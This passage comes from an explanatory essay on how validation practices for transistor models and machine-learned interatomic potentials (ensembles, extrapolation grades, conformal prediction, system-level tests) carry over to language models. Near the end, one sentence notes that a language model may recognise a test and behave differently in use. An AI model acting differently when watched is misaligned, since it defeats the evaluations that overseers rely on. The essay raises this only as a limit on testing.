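which rises steeply on both sides of zero. They fitted a sum of an *x*² term and an *x*³ term, giving most weight to positions near zero, where the particle spends most of its time. The result was 0.93*x*² + 0.21*x*³, with a typical error of 0.25. At *x* = −4, it gives an energy of 1.4 instead of 16. The fitted energy starts to fall again beyond about *x* = −3, so a simulated particle could cross the low barrier there and never come back. Fitting only the points −4 and 4 nearly doubled the typical error, to 0.46, but kept the particle in place. Checking that the energy rises towards both ends would have favoured the second fit, whereas the average error favoured the first.

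Of the six practices, this one carries over most directly, because it needs neither the correct answer nor access to the training data. It has already been used on language models, in D'Amour and colleagues' test that replaced a man with a woman in a sentence and in the physics problems with one condition changed. But people have to judge whether a reworded question still means the same thing, so most of these tests are less exact than rotating a molecule.

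Passing these tests is also weaker evidence than failing them, since a potential that gives zero energy for every arrangement would pass several of them. If the designers built a law into the network, the test of that law only checks for programming mistakes.

### Refitting and comparing

Engineers can repeat a parameter extraction from different starting values, and developers can train several networks and use the spread of their predictions as an estimate of the error.

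Kurniawan, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Comparative study of ensemble-based uncertainty quantification methods for neural network interatomic potentials*, tested this on carbon. They made 100 versions of a potential in each of four ways:

- training on different random samples of the data;
- starting from different random weights;
- switching off random units in one network;
- saving one network at different moments during training.

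On held-out data, the disagreement was usually about as large as the error. The next test was to calculate the energy of diamond, graphite and graphene (a single layer of graphite) as the crystals were compressed and stretched. As the crystals left the range of the training data, the disagreement grew at first, but more slowly than the error. Further out, the disagreement levelled off or shrank while the error kept growing. This happened with all four methods, and a different type of network showed similar overconfidence.

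Kurniawan and colleagues suspected that the hyperbolic tangent units in their networks had levelled off and made all the predictions alike. The units had levelled off in strongly compressed graphene, but they had also levelled off near graphene's normal spacing, so this can't be the whole explanation.

Lysogorskiy and colleagues had better results with the disagreement among three networks. It had a rank correlation of 0.85 with the force errors on their unfamiliar dataset, compared with 0.54 for their own grade. The two findings are compatible because disagreement can separate easy atoms from hard ones across a varied dataset and still badly underestimate the error on the hardest.

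Using different kinds of model may help, because copies of one model share its weaknesses. *Heterogeneous Ensemble Enables a Universal Uncertainty Metric for Atomistic Foundation Models* (2025) proposes this for interatomic potentials. Mixing models isn't a complete solution, though. The difference between the ReLU and sigmoid continuations of *x*² is a useful warning, but both soon fall well below the true value.

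Refitting therefore carries over as a way to detect errors. If the refitted versions disagree, at least some of them are wrong, but agreement outside the data is only weak evidence that they are right.

### Clamping, declining and guarantees

Clamping a compact model, as Maas's repair does below pinch-off, is suitable when the simulator will discard the result. It is dangerous when someone will act on the result, because a clamped value looks like any other. A model that returns no value shows where it doesn't apply, but someone then has to get the answer another way.

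For interatomic potentials, a quantum-mechanical calculation can supply new training data. Podryabinkin and Shapeev's program checks the extrapolation grade at every step of a simulation. If the grade is too high, the program runs a new calculation, adds the result to the training data, refits the potential and continues. In simulations of lithium at its melting point, a potential fitted once and never refitted failed after about 15 picoseconds on average, with atoms unrealistically close together. Adding a new calculation every 100 steps extended this to 150 picoseconds and took 1,500 calculations. Adding one only when the grade was too high produced half a microsecond of simulation without a failure and took about 50 calculations.

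In *Accelerating global search of adsorbate molecule position using machine-learning interatomic potentials* (2024), an arrangement with a grade of at least 2.1 becomes a candidate for the training data, and a grade above 10 stops the calculation.

Declining to predict helps less when the warning is only a weak guide to error. Lysogorskiy and colleagues tested a model on new materials, most of which resembled the training data, and left out every crystal with a grade above 1. This removed 20 percent of the crystals but cut the average error only from 17.7 to 16.3 millielectronvolts per atom. The removed crystals must have had an average error of about 23, not much worse than the 16.3 for the rest. Yu and colleagues scored detectors on a scale where 0 means declining at random and 1 means always declining the worst predictions first. The detectors averaged between 0.14 and 0.37.

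A developer can also give the predictions a statistical guarantee. In a method called conformal prediction, the developer sets aside 99 examples, sorts the model's errors on them by size, and uses the 90th smallest as a margin. The error on a new example from the same source is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the sorted list, so it will be within the margin at least 90 percent of the time. This holds even for a bad model, though the margin will be wide.

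The guarantee weakens if the source of the inputs changes. If a fifth of the new inputs come from another source, every prediction for them might be wrong, so the guarantee falls from 90 percent to 0.8 × 90, or 72 percent. If the same kinds of input have only become more or less common, and the new frequencies are known, the developer can restore the 90 percent by weighting the set-aside examples to match. Weighting cannot help with a kind of input that is missing from those examples.

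A guarantee based on a law can hold further outside the fitted data. If a transistor's current always rises with its gate voltage, the current measured at 1.0 V is a lower limit for the current at 1.2 V. This depends on the law still being true at 1.2 V, not on how many measurements the engineer took below 1.0 V.

### Testing in the finished system

The final test of a compact model is in whole circuits. According to Brooks and colleagues, circuit designers at Texas Instruments ultimately decide whether the model is useful.

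Learned models need this stage at least as much. Kurniawan and colleagues' carbon potentials had typical energy errors below 10 millielectronvolts per atom on held-out data. Yet for diamond, the predicted vibrations were badly wrong, and the predicted energy levelled off instead of rising when they stretched the crystal.

A simulation is harder for a model than a held-out test because each prediction affects the next input. A small error in the forces can move the atoms into an arrangement that the data don't cover, where the next error is larger. If the failing lithium simulations took steps of one femtosecond, as the training calculations did, they failed after about 15,000 steps on average. A test on a few thousand separate arrangements could easily include nothing like the arrangement that caused a failure.

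For language models, the finished system includes the search tools and other software around the model. In *TheoPhysEval*, for example, a test without web search would have missed Claude Opus 5.5's use of the wrong starting values. Developers can copy the practice of testing the finished system for a product with a definite job. A general assistant has no fixed specification, so such tests can cover only some of its uses.

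### What limits the transfer

The practices work for transistors partly because of favourable conditions, which other models share only in part.

| | Transistor | Group of atoms | Weather | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | A few voltages, sizes and a temperature | Positions and types of many atoms | Many variables at every grid point | Almost any text |
| Known laws | Partly known | Exact symmetries and conservation of energy | Partly known | Very few |
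| New data where needed | Quick measurement | Slow but routine calculation | Wait, or simulate | People must write and check examples |
| Does the subject change? | Slightly, between batches and with age | No | Slowly, with the climate | Yes, with language and users |

How well data can cover the input range depends mostly on the number of inputs. With four inputs, ten values of each make 10,000 combinations, which is practical to measure. With 20 inputs, there would be 10²⁰ combinations. Developers of large AI models can't cover the range evenly, so they depend on the data being dense where people will use the model.

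Repairing a model depends most on new data. The lithium potential stayed reliable because a program could compute a correct answer whenever the grade rose. Among a language model's tasks, mathematics and programming come closest to this, because a proof checker can confirm an answer and tests can catch many mistakes. For advice or research judgement, an expert may need hours to produce one example, and other experts may disagree with it.

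Device engineers can also assume that a transistor doesn't behave differently because someone is testing it. Højmark and colleagues could not assume this about language models, so they avoided stating the grader's preferences in the prompt. If a model can recognise a test, good results may not predict its behaviour in use.

### What broad training adds

Learned models also have an advantage over compact models, because what they learn from one group of materials can help with others. This is why a single interatomic potential can now cover much of the periodic table. By contrast, an engineer who fits the Curtice model to one transistor learns almost nothing about a transistor made of another material.

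Broad data can also turn extrapolation into interpolation. Lysogorskiy and colleagues found that 28.9 percent of the atoms in their second dataset had a high grade under a potential trained without that dataset, compared with 3.0 percent under one trained with it. In another experiment, they collected new training arrangements of aluminium by steering simulations towards high grades. A potential given these arrangements had half the error on liquid aluminium of one given the same number from ordinary simulations.

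Training on a broader range of data sometimes makes a model less accurate on familiar cases. The steered aluminium potential was slightly less accurate below about 700 kelvin. When Podryabinkin and Shapeev added liquid lithium to their training data, the force error on the liquid fell from about 12 to 0.06 eV/Å, but the error on the solid at 300 kelvin nearly doubled, to 0.030 eV/Å. Their potential had only 100 adjustable coefficients, and a large network has more capacity to fit both phases.

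Broad training can teach a model some things that its developers could not have written as a formula. FourCastNet could apply what it had learned about storms in one ocean to those in another without being given a rule for doing so. Language models combine methods from different areas of mathematics in new proofs. A device modeller, by contrast, can use only the regularities that someone has already put into an equation.

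The modeller knows what those regularities are and can often work out where they stop applying. For example, an engineer can use the characteristic length in BSIM3's formula for short transistors to estimate the size at which the effect becomes important. FourCastNet's developers had no such number, and Sun and colleagues had to retrain the model to find out where the storm patterns it had learned stopped applying.
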